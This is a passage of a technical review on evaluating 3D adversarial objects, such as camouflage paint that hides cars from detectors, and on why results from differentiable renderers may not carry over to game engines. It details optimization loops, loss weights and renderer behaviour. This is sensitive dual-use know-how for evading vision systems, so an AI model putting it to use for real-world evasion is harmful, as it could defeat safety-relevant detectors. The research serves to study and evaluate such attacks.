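# Differentiable renderers and photorealistic engines in the evaluation of 3D adversarial attacks

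## How a 3D adversarial object is made and scored

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with small changes to their pixels. A 3D adversarial object has the change on its surface or in its shape instead. For example, a computed paint pattern on a car can keep an object detector, a model that draws labeled boxes around the things in an image, from drawing a box around the car. The designer does not control the camera, so the pattern has to work from many angles and in changing light.

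Researchers usually search for such patterns on a digital model of the car rather than a real one. They draw the model with a renderer, a program that turns a 3D scene into an image. A differentiable renderer can also compute how the image changes with the object's texture, shape or lighting, so an attacker can improve the paint by gradient descent. Its lighting is usually simple, however. A game engine such as Unity or Unreal draws shadows, reflections and weather in real time but doesn't provide gradients. Most attackers therefore optimize through a differentiable renderer (the optimization renderer), and many also score the finished object on images from that same program. This doesn't test whether the object still works when a different program (the evaluation renderer) draws it.

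### The optimization loop

In a typical case, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) optimized a car's camouflage to make the detector YOLO-V3 miss that car in a street scene.

The attacker starts with a mesh, which is a surface of small flat triangles in the shape of the car, and a texture, which is a flat image that holds the paint. A UV map gives every point on the mesh a position in the texture. The attacker may change only the texture's pixels, called texels. Wang and colleagues left the glass, tires and lights unchanged and initialized the rest with random noise.

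The attacker next needs a camera position from which to render the object. Wang and colleagues had 12,500 training images from CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4, with the camera position recorded for each. For every image, they used a differentiable renderer $R$ to draw the car's mesh $M$ with the current texture $T$ from the same camera $c$, which gave a picture of the car alone, $O = R(M, T; c)$.

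That picture has no street in it, so the attacker pastes the car into one. A segmentation network finds the pixels of the original car in the simulator image $B$ and turns them into a mask $m$, with 1 on the car and 0 everywhere else. The composite is

$$I = m \cdot O + (1-m)\cdot B .$$

The street in $I$ comes from the game engine, and the car comes from the differentiable renderer. The image therefore does not test the paint in CARLA, although readers can easily mistake it for such a test.

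Other attacks handle this step differently. The RAUCA attack, in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), adds the rendered car to the background and then randomly rescales, shifts and brightens the whole picture. The renderer in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) returns the mask with the image. The edge of the mask gives the car's true bounding box, so a few backgrounds without cars are enough.

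The detector then runs on $I$. For each candidate box, YOLO-V3 outputs a position, a size, an objectness score (the confidence that the box contains an object) and a probability for each class. Wang and colleagues built their loss $L$ from the overlap between the predicted and true boxes (weight 0.05), the objectness score (1.0) and the probability of "car" (0.5). As these three terms fall, the detector gets closer to missing the car. They also added a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, which makes the paint look less noisy.

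The last step runs backwards through everything above, by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial O}\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}.$$

An attacker with full access to the detector's weights can compute $\partial L/\partial I$ from the detector. The term $\partial I/\partial O$ is the mask $m$, so only pixels on the car contribute to the gradient. The last term, $\partial O/\partial T$, measures how each pixel of the drawn car responds to each texel, and a game engine does not supply it. An optimizer moves every texel a small step against its gradient, and the loop repeats with other images. Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 for five passes through the training set.

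Most later work uses the same loop with small changes. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), which joins a differentiable renderer to Unreal Engine 5, renders a batch of frames, computes the detector's loss, takes the gradient for each texel and updates the texture. After each update, it pulls the texture back to within a fixed distance of the original paint.

### Averaging over cameras and lights

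A single view is not enough. Texels on the far side of the car receive no gradient from it, and a pattern that fits one angle may fail a few degrees away. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimizing the average loss over a whole distribution of viewing conditions, a method they named Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For the car it reads

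$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\ \ell\sim p(\ell)}\Big[\,L\big(F(\Phi(R(M,T;c,\ell)))\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a random camera, $\ell$ a random light, $\Phi$ the pasting step and $F$ the detector. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a few cameras and lights at random and uses their mean loss. In the attack of Wang and colleagues the training images supply the cameras. Their formula has no variable for light, so nothing in it ties the shading of the car to the weather in the background image.

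The expectation is taken over cameras and lights, but every sample uses the same renderer $R$. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution, which in most attacks include a change of renderer.

Their own experiment was a targeted attack on image classifiers, models that give a whole image one label. They looked for textures that would make a classifier assign an object to a randomly chosen wrong class from any side. They maximized the expected log-probability of that class, minus a penalty for visible color change. For a fixed pose and light, each pixel of a simple rendering is a linear combination of texels plus a constant, so the image is $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture and $M$ is a matrix here, not the mesh. They modified an ordinary renderer to return the texture coordinates behind each pixel, built $M$ and $b$ from them,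 and differentiated $Mx + b$, without a differentiable renderer in today's sense. Each step used a batch of 40 views, at least 8 of them new, with any rotation of the object, a narrow range of camera distances and plain backgrounds. For objects they meant to print, they also sampled brightness, camera noise and errors in the printer's colors.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls this perhaps the first work to put adversarial textures on complex 3D shapes. Attacks have since spread beyond textures. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 works on differentiable rendering and adversarial attacks, and classes 24 of them as attacks. Fifteen change texture, seven geometry, five the object's pose, two the illumination and one the sensor, and some change more than one. The most common goals are misclassification (18 works) and missed or faulty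 detection (17). Ten works lower the model's confidence, one attacks motion estimation and one attacks depth estimation.

A shape attack follows the same loop with vertices in place of texels. In the version that Hull and colleagues reproduce, the attacker moves the vertex positions $V$ by

$$\Delta V = -\gamma\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\cdot\frac{\partial N}{\partial V}\right),$$

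where $L$ is again the loss, $I$ the image, $N$ the direction each triangle faces and $\gamma$ the step size. Here the gradient reaches the shape entirely through the shading. Moving a vertex tilts its triangles, and tilted triangles catch the light differently. An attack of this sort leans on the renderer's light model even more directly than a paint pattern does.

### Measures of success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose, such as "rifle" for a turtle. Researchers don't agree on how to apply these terms to object detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies making an object vanish as targeted, because the attacker wants the specific result "background". Phute and colleagues, however, call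 their main evasion attack untargeted.

The most common score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images on which the attack achieves its goal. Definitions differ in which images they include in the total. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) divides by all adversarial images. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated attacks on radar target recognition, divides by only the images that the model classified correctly without the attack. Wang and colleagues likewise count only cars that were detected before the repainting, and the attack succeeds if the car is missed or mislabeled afterward.

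The difference matters because detectors also miss ordinary cars. Phute and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimizer in Unreal Engine 5, and in 14 of them the detector missed the object with its normal texture. An ASR over all frames would count all of those misses as successful attacks.

In an invented example, an attacker renders the same 100 views of a car in the optimization renderer and in a game engine used for evaluation. Ordinary cars look odd in the optimization renderer, so the detector finds the unaltered car in only 60 frames there, compared with 95 in the engine. With the adversarial paint, it finds the car in 30 frames in the optimization renderer and 65 in the engine, and in each of these frames it also found the unaltered car. The last column gives the retained share, which is the attack's effect in the evaluation renderer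 divided by its effect in the optimization renderer.

| | Optimization renderer | Game engine | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car found | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 | |
| Painted car found | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 | |
| ASR over all frames | 70% | 35% | 0.50 |
| ASR over frames where the unaltered car was found | 50% | 32% | 0.63 |
| Drop in detection rate | 30 points | 30 points | 1.00 |

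The paint hides the car in 30 frames in both renderers, but the crude ASR makes the attack appear to lose half its effect in the engine. This is because the crude ASR also counts frames in which the unaltered car would go undetected, which make up 40% of frames in the optimization renderer. The conditional ASR removes most of this distortion but still divides by a different base in each renderer. The drop in detection rate (for a classifier, the drop in accuracy) only counts frames. None of the three metrics is right for every purpose, and a reader can convert between them only if the study also reports the score of the unaltered object.

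A classifier's errors on unaltered objects inflate the success rate of targeted attacks less than that of untargeted ones. In the renderings of Athalye and colleagues, the classifier labeled the unaltered objects correctly in only 68.8% of views, so almost a third of views would have counted as successes for an untargeted attack before any change to the objects. The classifier gave the unaltered objects the randomly chosen target label in 0.01% of views.

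For detectors, many studies report average precision instead. The evaluator counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection with the true box, divided by their union, is at least 0.5. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes, the evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each point the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, and mAP@50 is its mean over the object classes. Both run from 0 to 1, and a lower value means a stronger attack. With one car per frame and no incorrect boxes, average precision equals the share of frames in which the detector finds the car. Incorrect boxes with higher confidence than the correct ones lower it further.

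Wang and colleagues report P@0.5, a simpler measure than mAP@50, which gives the percentage of cars correctly detected at the same overlap threshold. On their simulated test set, P@0.5 fell from 92.07% to 32.07% for YOLO-V5. The two measures are not interchangeable, and neither can be used to judge an attack without a comparison.

That comparison uses two baselines, the same object with its normal (benign) texture and the object with a random, unoptimized texture. The random baseline is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. In one test by Phute and colleagues, the detector DETR scored an mAP@50 of 1.00 on a car with normal paint at night and 0.00 on the same car with a random texture. If DETR also scores 0.00 on an optimized texture in that scene, the result doesn't show that the optimized texture works better than a random one.

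### Where the test images come from

The same score can mean different things depending on what produced the test images. The easiest test uses new views from the renderer used to optimize the object. Athalye and colleagues made 200 adversarial textures for ten digital objects and rendered each in 100 new random poses. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of them. Wang and colleagues rendered 4,320 views of their car on a plain background, and the ASR ranged from 68.6% to 100% depending on distance and direction. They optimized against YOLO-V3 but scored the views with YOLO-V5, so they tested on a different detector with the same renderer.

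Adversarial objects can also be tested physically. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%, while it recognized unaltered prints every time. Wang and colleagues printed their camouflage on paper, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs. YOLO-V5 detected the plain toy car in all of them and the camouflaged one in 65.28%, which puts the ASR near 35%, far below that of any rendered group. This drop can't be attributed to the renderer, because the printer, the toy's proportions, the phone camera and the surroundings all changed at the same time.

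Re-rendering falls between the two. The object stays digital, but the test images are drawn with a renderer that wasn't used to make it. This test matters most here because an experimenter can in principle change only the renderer and keep the mesh, texture, camera positions and detector fixed, which is impossible with photographs. In practice, something else often changes too, such as how the texture wraps around the mesh or which detector is used for scoring. Hull and colleagues name five works that used non-differentiable tools, including Unreal Engine, Unity, Blender and MeshLab, for their digital experiments, but not all five used them to re-render a finished object.

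## What differentiable renderers compute and what game engines add

The optimization loop runs its renderer forward to draw the image and backward to compute the derivative. Either pass can be approximate, and the effect on the attack depends on which one is.

If an attack scores high in the optimization renderer but low in a game engine, the renderer's simplified image is a much more likely cause than a bad gradient. An error in the gradient moves the texels or vertices the wrong way or by the wrong amount, so the search ends with a weaker attack and a lower score in the optimization renderer itself. An error in the image may not affect the search. The optimizer then finds paint that works well on unrealistic pictures, and an attacker who tests the object on more of the same pictures won't notice the problem.

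Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, make this distinction when they review earlier renderers, one of which they fault on both counts. Their own renderer shows how far the two can come apart. Its derivatives follow exactly from its formulas, but the formulas assume surfaces without gloss, very distant light sources, and light that goes straight from the source to the surface to the camera. The gradient is accurate for a simplified picture. (This is the renderer behind the shape attack in the previous section. It ignores changes in which triangle a pixel shows, because an infinitesimal movement causes none.)

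It helps to write the whole of rendering as one formula, as Laine, Hellsten and colleagues do in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020). The color of pixel $i$ is

$$I_i = \text{filter}_{x,y}\Big(\text{shade}\big(M(P(x,y)),\ \text{lights}\big)\Big)(x_i, y_i).$$

$P(x,y)$ is the scene point visible at position $(x,y)$ in the image, and $M$ gives the surface properties at that point, including the texture color. The function "shade" computes a color from these properties and the lights, and "filter" averages the colors around the pixel's center. A texture attack changes only $M$, while a shape attack also changes $P$. Most research on differentiable renderers has focused on $P$.

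### Gradients at the edges of triangles

An ordinary rasterizer first projects the vertices onto the image, which is a smooth operation. It then finds the triangles that cover each pixel and displays the nearest, as *GenDR* (2022) describes. Suppose a gray pixel lies just outside a white triangle. As a vertex moves toward the pixel, the pixel stays gray until the triangle's edge crosses its center, then turns white. The derivative of the pixel's color with respect to the vertex's position is zero before and after this jump and undefined at the jump. The renderer is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, but the zero derivative gives an optimizer no direction in which to move the vertex.

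Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, left the picture alone and replaced the derivative. Their program, usually known as the Neural Mesh Renderer, draws each pixel by ordinary rasterization. In the backward pass it treats the jump as if it were a ramp. Let $\delta^x_i$ be the distance that vertex $i$ would have to move for the edge to reach the center of pixel $j$, and let $\delta^I_j$ be the change in the pixel's color when it does. The renderer then uses

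$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} \delta^I_j/\delta^x_i & \text{if } \delta^P_j\,\delta^I_j < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta^P_j$ is the error signal that arrives at the pixel from the loss. If the pixel has brightness 0.2, the triangle has brightness 0.8 and the edge is 3 pixels away, the slope is $0.6/3 = 0.2$ per pixel of movement, although the true derivative is zero. The condition on the right switches the slope off when the color change would increase the loss. For a pixel inside the triangle, Kato and colleagues add up the slopes for movement to the left and to the right. They also block the gradient where another surface hides the edge.

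They considered drawing the ramp in the forward pass too, but then a triangle's color would leak outside its edges. Because the forward pass keeps edges sharp, the gradient comes from a different function than the image does. Laine and colleagues object that the renderer "hallucinates" gradients at edges and that these gradients are inconsistent with its image.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, made the opposite choice and changed the picture so that it has a real derivative. In their renderer a triangle $j$ covers a pixel $i$ by a degree between 0 and 1:

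$$\mathcal{D}^i_j = \text{sigmoid}\left(\delta^i_j\,\frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, and $\delta^i_j$ is $+1$ inside the triangle and $-1$ outside. Coverage is 0.5 exactly on the edge. With the default $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, it is 0.73 at a distance of 0.01 inside the edge, 0.27 at 0.01 outside, and 0.02 at 0.02 outside. If the image is 2 units wide and 256 pixels across, 0.01 is about 1.3 pixels, so the default blur is narrow, though a larger $\sigma$ widens it.

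The renderer then has to decide which triangle's color to show. An ordinary rasterizer takes the nearest one. Soft Rasterizer mixes the colors $C^i_j$ of all triangles with the background color $C_b$:

$$I^i = \sum_j w^i_j C^i_j + w^i_b C_b, \qquad w^i_j = \frac{\mathcal{D}^i_j \exp(z^i_j/\gamma)}{\sum_k \mathcal{D}^i_k \exp(z^i_k/\gamma) + \exp(\epsilon/\gamma)}.$$

The value $z^i_j$ is the normalized inverse depth, which is larger for nearer surfaces, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives the background its weight. The default $\gamma$ is also $10^{-4}$. If two triangles cover a pixel equally and their inverse depths differ by 0.001, the nearer one outweighs the other by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If they differ by 0.0001, their weights split 73 to 27, and the hidden surface shows through. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ go to zero, the image approaches that of an ordinary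 rasterizer.

Because every triangle has some weight in every pixel, hidden triangles also receive gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a hidden part of a shape can then move into view during the search. Laine and colleagues argue instead that a triangle with no effect on the image should receive a gradient of zero. They also note that blur makes opaque surfaces transparent around their edges, so the user has to trade a correct image against a useful gradient. Which side is right depends on the task. Someone who fits a shape to a photograph wants the far-reaching gradient and can discard the blurred pictures afterward. But if an attacker measures the success rate on the blurred pictures, their inaccuracies can affect the reported result.

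### Three renderers in current use

PyTorch3D builds on the soft approach but makes it faster and easier to modify. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) splits the renderer into a rasterizer and a shader. For each pixel, the rasterizer returns only the $K$ nearest triangles, with the pixel's position inside each triangle and its distance from the edge. The user sets $K$, the number of faces per pixel, and the blur radius, which determines how far outside its edge a triangle can affect a pixel. With one face per pixel, a blur radius of zero and hard blending, PyTorch3D draws the same sharp edges as an ordinary rasterizer, so readers can't tell whether a study's images were blurred just from knowing that it used PyTorch3D.

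The shader computes a color for each of the $K$ triangles and blends them. Ravi and colleagues provide several shaders. Flat shading gives a whole triangle one brightness. Gouraud shading computes the brightness at the vertices and interpolates between them, while Phong shading interpolates the surface direction and computes the brightness at every pixel. A silhouette shader draws only the outline. The color shaders are local, meaning that they light each point without accounting for the rest of the scene, so a car's mirror casts no shadow on its door. Users can write their own shaders, but an attack that uses the standard ones has this limit.

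Laine and colleagues built nvdiffrast to use the same graphics hardware as games. It offers four differentiable operations: rasterization, interpolation of values across a triangle, texture filtering and antialiasing (the smoothing of jagged edges). As in a game, each point on a surface is either visible or hidden, with nothing in between. Gradients for moving edges come from the antialiasing step, which blends colors along an outline, so a small shift of the outline changes the blend. Users write their own shading code to run between these operations. An attacker could therefore add glossy highlights, but nvdiffrast has no built-in way to compute indirect light or the shadow of one object on another.

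Nvdiffrast's texture filtering directly affects paint. When a car is far away, one pixel covers many texels, but a renderer that reads the texture at a single point uses only one texel or a mix of the closest few. Games use mip-maps, a stack of smaller and smaller copies of the texture in which each texel is an average of several texels in the copy above. Nvdiffrast reads from the same kind of stack and passes gradients back through it. If 10 texels lie under one pixel, all 10 receive some of the gradient, and the optimizer works with the average that a game would display.

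Mitsuba 3 instead traces light paths. A ray leaves the camera, hits a surface, continues in a randomly chosen direction, and may bounce several times before it reaches a light. The renderer averages many such paths to compute the pixel's color. This produces shadows without a separate method, because a path to the sun contributes nothing if a wall blocks it. It also accounts for light that bounces off the road onto the car. The random choices add noise to both the image and the gradient, and this noise decreases as the number of paths grows.

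The calculation takes a lot of time and memory. Laine and colleagues reported that recursive light simulation in the preceding version, Mitsuba 2, took seconds or minutes per image, whereas an optimization with millions of steps needs each image in milliseconds. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, adds that the memory needed for scenes with a lot of reflected light limited the image size and the number of polygons. Mitsuba 3 runs on a new compiler, which *Dr.Jit* (2022) presents. The compiler records the rendering calculation, removes the parts that don't affect the requested gradient, and translates the rest into code for the graphics card or the processor.

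In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) chose Mitsuba over alternatives such as PyTorch3D for their attack software, partly because ray tracing gives more photorealistic images. They also point out that neither program has simulation features or complex weather. Mitsuba's better light model only helps if the attacker turns it on. According to Laine and colleagues, users can set Mitsuba 2 to compute only the first visible surface and local shading, which saves time but removes the effects that distinguish it from a simple rasterizer.

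### Why soft edges matter little for paint

A texture attack leaves the mesh where it is. Once the camera is fixed, the visible point $P$ at each position in the image is fixed too, and nobody needs its derivative. In a renderer with simple lighting, the color of pixel $p$ is

$$I_p = s_p \sum_t w_{pt}\,T_t + h_p,$$

where $T_t$ is the color of texel $t$, $w_{pt}$ is its share of the pixel, $s_p$ is the amount of light that the paint scatters toward the camera per unit of reflectance, and $h_p$ is light that reaches the camera without taking on the paint's color, such as a reflection of the sky. This has the same form as the $Mx + b$ that Athalye and colleagues extracted from an ordinary renderer. The derivative with respect to a texel is $s_p w_{pt}$, and a standard rasterizer already knows both factors.

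When an attack changes only an object's paint, the gradient is exact for the image that the renderer draws, without the ramps or blurring used to approximate gradients at edges. According to Hull and colleagues, the camouflage attack of Wang and colleagues used the Neural Mesh Renderer for optimization. The car's shape never changed, so the renderer's approximate gradients at triangle edges did not affect the result. The quality of renderers' edge gradients is therefore a poor guide to which one is better for paint.

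Soft edges can do slight harm because they add image error without improving the texture gradient. This error is mostly confined to outlines. A rectangle 200 pixels wide and 80 pixels high has 556 of its 16,000 pixels on its border, or 3.5%, and a narrow blur changes those pixels most. Errors in $s_p$ and $h_p$ also affect the remaining 96.5%.

The simplest renderers set these quantities crudely. Kato and colleagues use

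$$I^l_j = \big(l^a + (n^d\cdot n_j)\,l^d\big)\,I_j,$$

where $l^a$ is the strength of ambient light, which arrives equally from everywhere, $l^d$ is the strength of one directional light, and $n^d$ and $n_j$ are the directions of the light and of the surface. In the notation above, $h_p$ is zero, and $s_p$ depends only on the angle of the surface. A flat car door has the same $s_p$ from end to end, whatever stands between it and the sun.

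They also store paint as a separate small texture for each triangle, addressed by position within the triangle, whereas a game engine uses a flat image with a UV map. The attacker therefore has to convert the finished paint to move it into an engine, and the conversion can alter the pattern before the engine renders it.

Edge gradients matter for shape attacks. Hull and colleagues describe one such attack, MeshAdv, which used the Neural Mesh Renderer to move vertices and fool classifiers and detectors. The renderer's approximate edge gradients can influence the search, and the lighting also affects how the deformed surface looks. If the attack does poorly in another renderer, the cause is therefore harder to isolate than it is for a texture attack.

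### What a game engine adds

The steps below follow the order in which a modern engine such as Unreal processes a frame, starting with the paint. Engines run some of this work in parallel, and the user can switch much of it off.

**Texture filtering.** The engine first looks up the texture, usually through mip-maps, so fine patterns blur into their average with distance. This lookup is part of the material calculation, which takes images as input, according to Epic Games' *Unreal Engine Materials*. Unreal can also shift the lookup toward a sharper copy of the texture to compensate for rendering at a reduced resolution. According to Epic Games' *Temporal Upscalers in Unreal Engine*, this automatic shift can cause problems for textures with many small details when the internal resolution is low. Adversarial paint that starts from random noise often has such details.

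**Materials.** Engines use physically based rendering (PBR), in which a few properties determine how a surface reflects light. Epic Games' *Physically Based Materials in Unreal Engine* lists base color, roughness, metallic and specular, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughness ranges from 0 for a mirror to 1 for a matte surface. The default specular value of 0.5 corresponds to a reflection of about 4%, which Epic considers accurate for the vast majority of materials. Epic advises against setting specular to 0 even for very matte materials, so the term $h_p$ should never vanish completely.

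Unity's standard shader has similar inputs, with smoothness in place of roughness. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) contrast it with renderers that lack PBR, such as PyTorch3D, where a single image, the diffuse map, holds most of this information. An attack made in PyTorch3D supplies a color for each texel but no gloss value. Somebody has to choose the gloss when importing the object into the engine, so the same colors can end up on chalky paint or a polished hood. On a surface marked as metal, which has no diffuse reflection, the pattern appears only as a tint on whatever the car reflects.

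**Direct light and cast shadows.** The engine computes how much light each visible point receives from the sun and from lamps, and checks whether anything blocks it. In the formula for $I_p$, a shadow reduces $s_p$ for some pixels but not for their neighbors. A tree can cast dozens of these shadow boundaries on a car.

Indirect light reaches a car after bouncing off the road, walls and other cars. It brightens shadows and carries color, so a red wall makes nearby white paint slightly pink. Unreal Engine 5 has a system for this called Lumen. *UNDREAM* uses Unreal 5.7, but its comparison of simulators lists CARLA with Unreal 4.26, which predates Lumen.

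Fog between the car and the camera removes some of the car's light and adds its own. If a fraction $t$ of the light gets through and the fog has color $F$, a color $C$ on the car becomes $tC + (1-t)F$. The color difference between any two texels shrinks to $t$ times its original value, and the whole car shifts toward the color of the fog.

**Antialiasing and upscaling.** Unreal's temporal methods combine the current frame with earlier ones. According to Epic, they run after depth of field and before motion blur, and therefore before tone mapping, although many descriptions of graphics pipelines put antialiasing last. Epic Games' *Temporal Super Resolution in Unreal Engine* describes how the engine renders at a lower internal resolution and spreads the computation needed for a sharp image over many frames. In *TSR feedback thread*, Abadie, who wrote this component at Epic, stresses that every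 rendered 3D pixel passes through it.

Each test image therefore depends partly on the frames before it. The method has a usable history when the camera moves smoothly around the car, but not when the experimenter jumps between unrelated viewpoints and saves the first frame at each, so fine texture may look different in those frames. In their standard form, the differentiable renderers discussed above do not depend on earlier frames in this way.

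**Exposure and tone mapping.** Up to this point the engine's color values have no upper limit, because the sun's reflection can be far brighter than white paper. Tone mapping compresses these values into the limited range of a monitor or image file. Epic Games' *Color Grading and the Filmic Tonemapper in Unreal Engine* places it at the end of post-processing. Unreal's default is an S-shaped curve modeled on film, with a lower end (the toe) that controls dark colors and an upper end (the shoulder) that controls bright ones. Very bright colors turn white instead of staying saturated, so a strong red texel in full glare may lose its redness. Exposure scales the colors before tone mapping. Raising Unreal's exposure setting from 0 to 3 makes them eight times brighter.

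The manual for Unity 5.6, an old release, lists three tone-mapping modes: none, neutral and filmic. The neutral curve changes hue and saturation very little. With no tone mapping, the engine cuts off every value above 1, so two bright texels of different colors can become identical. Two studies that both report results "in Unity" may therefore have tested the detector on noticeably different paint colors.

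Fog and tone mapping affect the whole frame, including the street around the car. A pasted object, such as the one in the previous section's composite images, lacks these effects unless the attacker imitates them. Phute, Hull and colleagues give an example of a patch that fools the model when pasted into a simulator image but fails when placed in the simulated scene, where the lighting changes its appearance. They show only this one example and report no success rate for it. Some attackers have tried to make the optimization renderer's output more like the engine's by training the renderer on images from the engine.

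### Two texels in sun, shade and glare

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these steps can change a pattern. Two neighboring gray texels, A and B, have reflectances of 0.60 and 0.20. For comparison, Epic gives measured base colors of 0.56 for ocean ice and 0.21 for green grass.

The optimization renderer uses the lighting formula of Kato and colleagues, with an ambient strength of 0.2 and a directional strength of 1.0. The angle of the light reduces the directional term to 0.7. The factor $s_p$ is therefore $0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9$, and the two pixels get values of 0.54 and 0.18, a difference of 0.36.

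The engine has a sun and a sky of the same strength, but it ends with an S-shaped tone curve:

$$f(x) = \frac{(ex)^2}{(ex)^2 + 0.25}.$$

Here $x$ is the light arriving from the surface and $e$ is the exposure, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. The curve stands in for Unreal's own function. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out fog, color and the encoding used for monitors.

In the shadow cases, an obstacle blocks the sun and leaves only the ambient light of 0.2. The highlight adds 1.0 to each texel. The sky reflection adds 0.10 to each, which is 4% of the 2.5 brightness of a patch of sky.

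| Case | Light from A | Light from B | Difference in light | Difference in pixel value | Share of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization renderer | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Engine, sunlit | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 118% |
| Engine, shadow | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Engine, sun with highlight | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Engine, shadow with sky reflection | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 25% |
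| The same with three times the exposure | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 62% |

In plain sunlight, contrast is higher in the engine than in the optimization renderer because the S-curve is steep in the middle, so an engine doesn't always wash out a pattern. In shadow, A still sends three times as much light as B, but both values are small, and the toe of the curve pushes them closer together.

The highlight adds the same amount of light to both texels, so the difference in light stays at 0.36. The loss occurs entirely in the tone curve, whose shoulder squeezes both values toward white. A renderer needs both highlights and tone mapping to reproduce this loss. The sky reflection reduces the ratio of A to B from 3 to about 1.6 but nearly doubles the final difference, because the extra light lifts both texels off the toe of the curve. A higher exposure, such as an automatic camera might choose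 for a dark street, recovers even more of the difference.

These cases can all occur on one car in one frame, with a sunlit door, a shaded sill and a glaring roof. An attacker who varies the brightness of the whole car during optimization multiplies every texel by the same factor, which never produces such a mixture. The boundaries between the regions also add new patterns. Where the edge of a shadow crosses an area painted entirely with A, the light drops from 0.54 to 0.12. This drop of 0.42, which was absent during optimization, is larger than the difference between the two texels.

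The pattern can disappear completely at a distance. If a distant pixel covers A and B equally, its mip-map entry is 0.40. If the pattern repeats, the neighboring pixel's entry is also 0.40, and no change in lighting or exposure can restore the difference.

The percentages in the table don't predict how much of an attack's success survives. A detector may react strongly to a faint pattern in the right place and ignore a bold one elsewhere, and only tests with the finished object in the engine can settle that. For planning such tests, it is useful to know which of these effects the optimization renderer already contained:

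| Renderer | Gradients | Edges in the image | Shading | Cast shadows and indirect light | Texture storage and lookup | Built-in tone mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer | Yes, with an invented slope at edges | Hard | Ambient and directional light on matte surfaces | No | Small texture for each triangle | No |
| Soft Rasterizer | Yes, consistent with its own image | Blurred | Local, for example Phong | No | Vertex colors | No |
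| PyTorch3D | Yes | Hard or blurred | Flat, Gouraud or Phong | No | UV map or vertex colors | No |
| nvdiffrast | Yes, at edges through antialiasing | Hard with antialiasing | User's own code | No | UV map with mip-maps | No |
| Mitsuba 3 | Yes, along light paths | Average of many samples | Physically based | Yes, unless switched off | UV map | No |
| Unreal Engine 5 | No | Temporal upscaling or other antialiasing | Physically based | Yes | UV map with mip-maps | Yes, filmic by default |
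| Unity | No | Depends on settings | Physically based | Yes | UV map with mip-maps | Optional |

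## Adversarial objects re-rendered in Mitsuba, MeshLab and Blender

*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) isolates the effect of changing renderers unusually well. The paper attacks an object's shape by using the Neural Mesh Renderer to move vertices, then renders the finished meshes in a second program with the same camera, light and classifier. The objects have a single plain color, so no textures had to be converted between the programs' formats.

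The shape attack of Liu, Tao and colleagues was criticized for relying on a custom renderer, because this makes it hard to tell whether the weakness comes from the renderer or from the altered object.

### Plain shapes in Mitsuba

Xiao and colleagues took meshes from seven classes in PASCAL3D+, a dataset with 3D models of everyday objects: airplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. They attacked two image classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, which choose among the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet photo collection. They gave each object a random camera position and a random light, then held both fixed. For each view, they tried to make the classifier give each of the other six labels in turn.

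The loss had two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2 .$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier's output moves toward the target label. The sum compares the displacement $\Delta v_i$ of each vertex with those of its neighbors $\mathcal{N}(i)$, so it allows a whole wing to shift slightly but penalizes spikes.

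The targeted attack by Xiao and colleagues succeeded in the Neural Mesh Renderer in 100% of cases against DenseNet and 99.8% against Inception-v3. The changes to the objects were small, and 49 people who were shown the altered objects for two seconds each chose the true class over the target class in 99.29% of trials.

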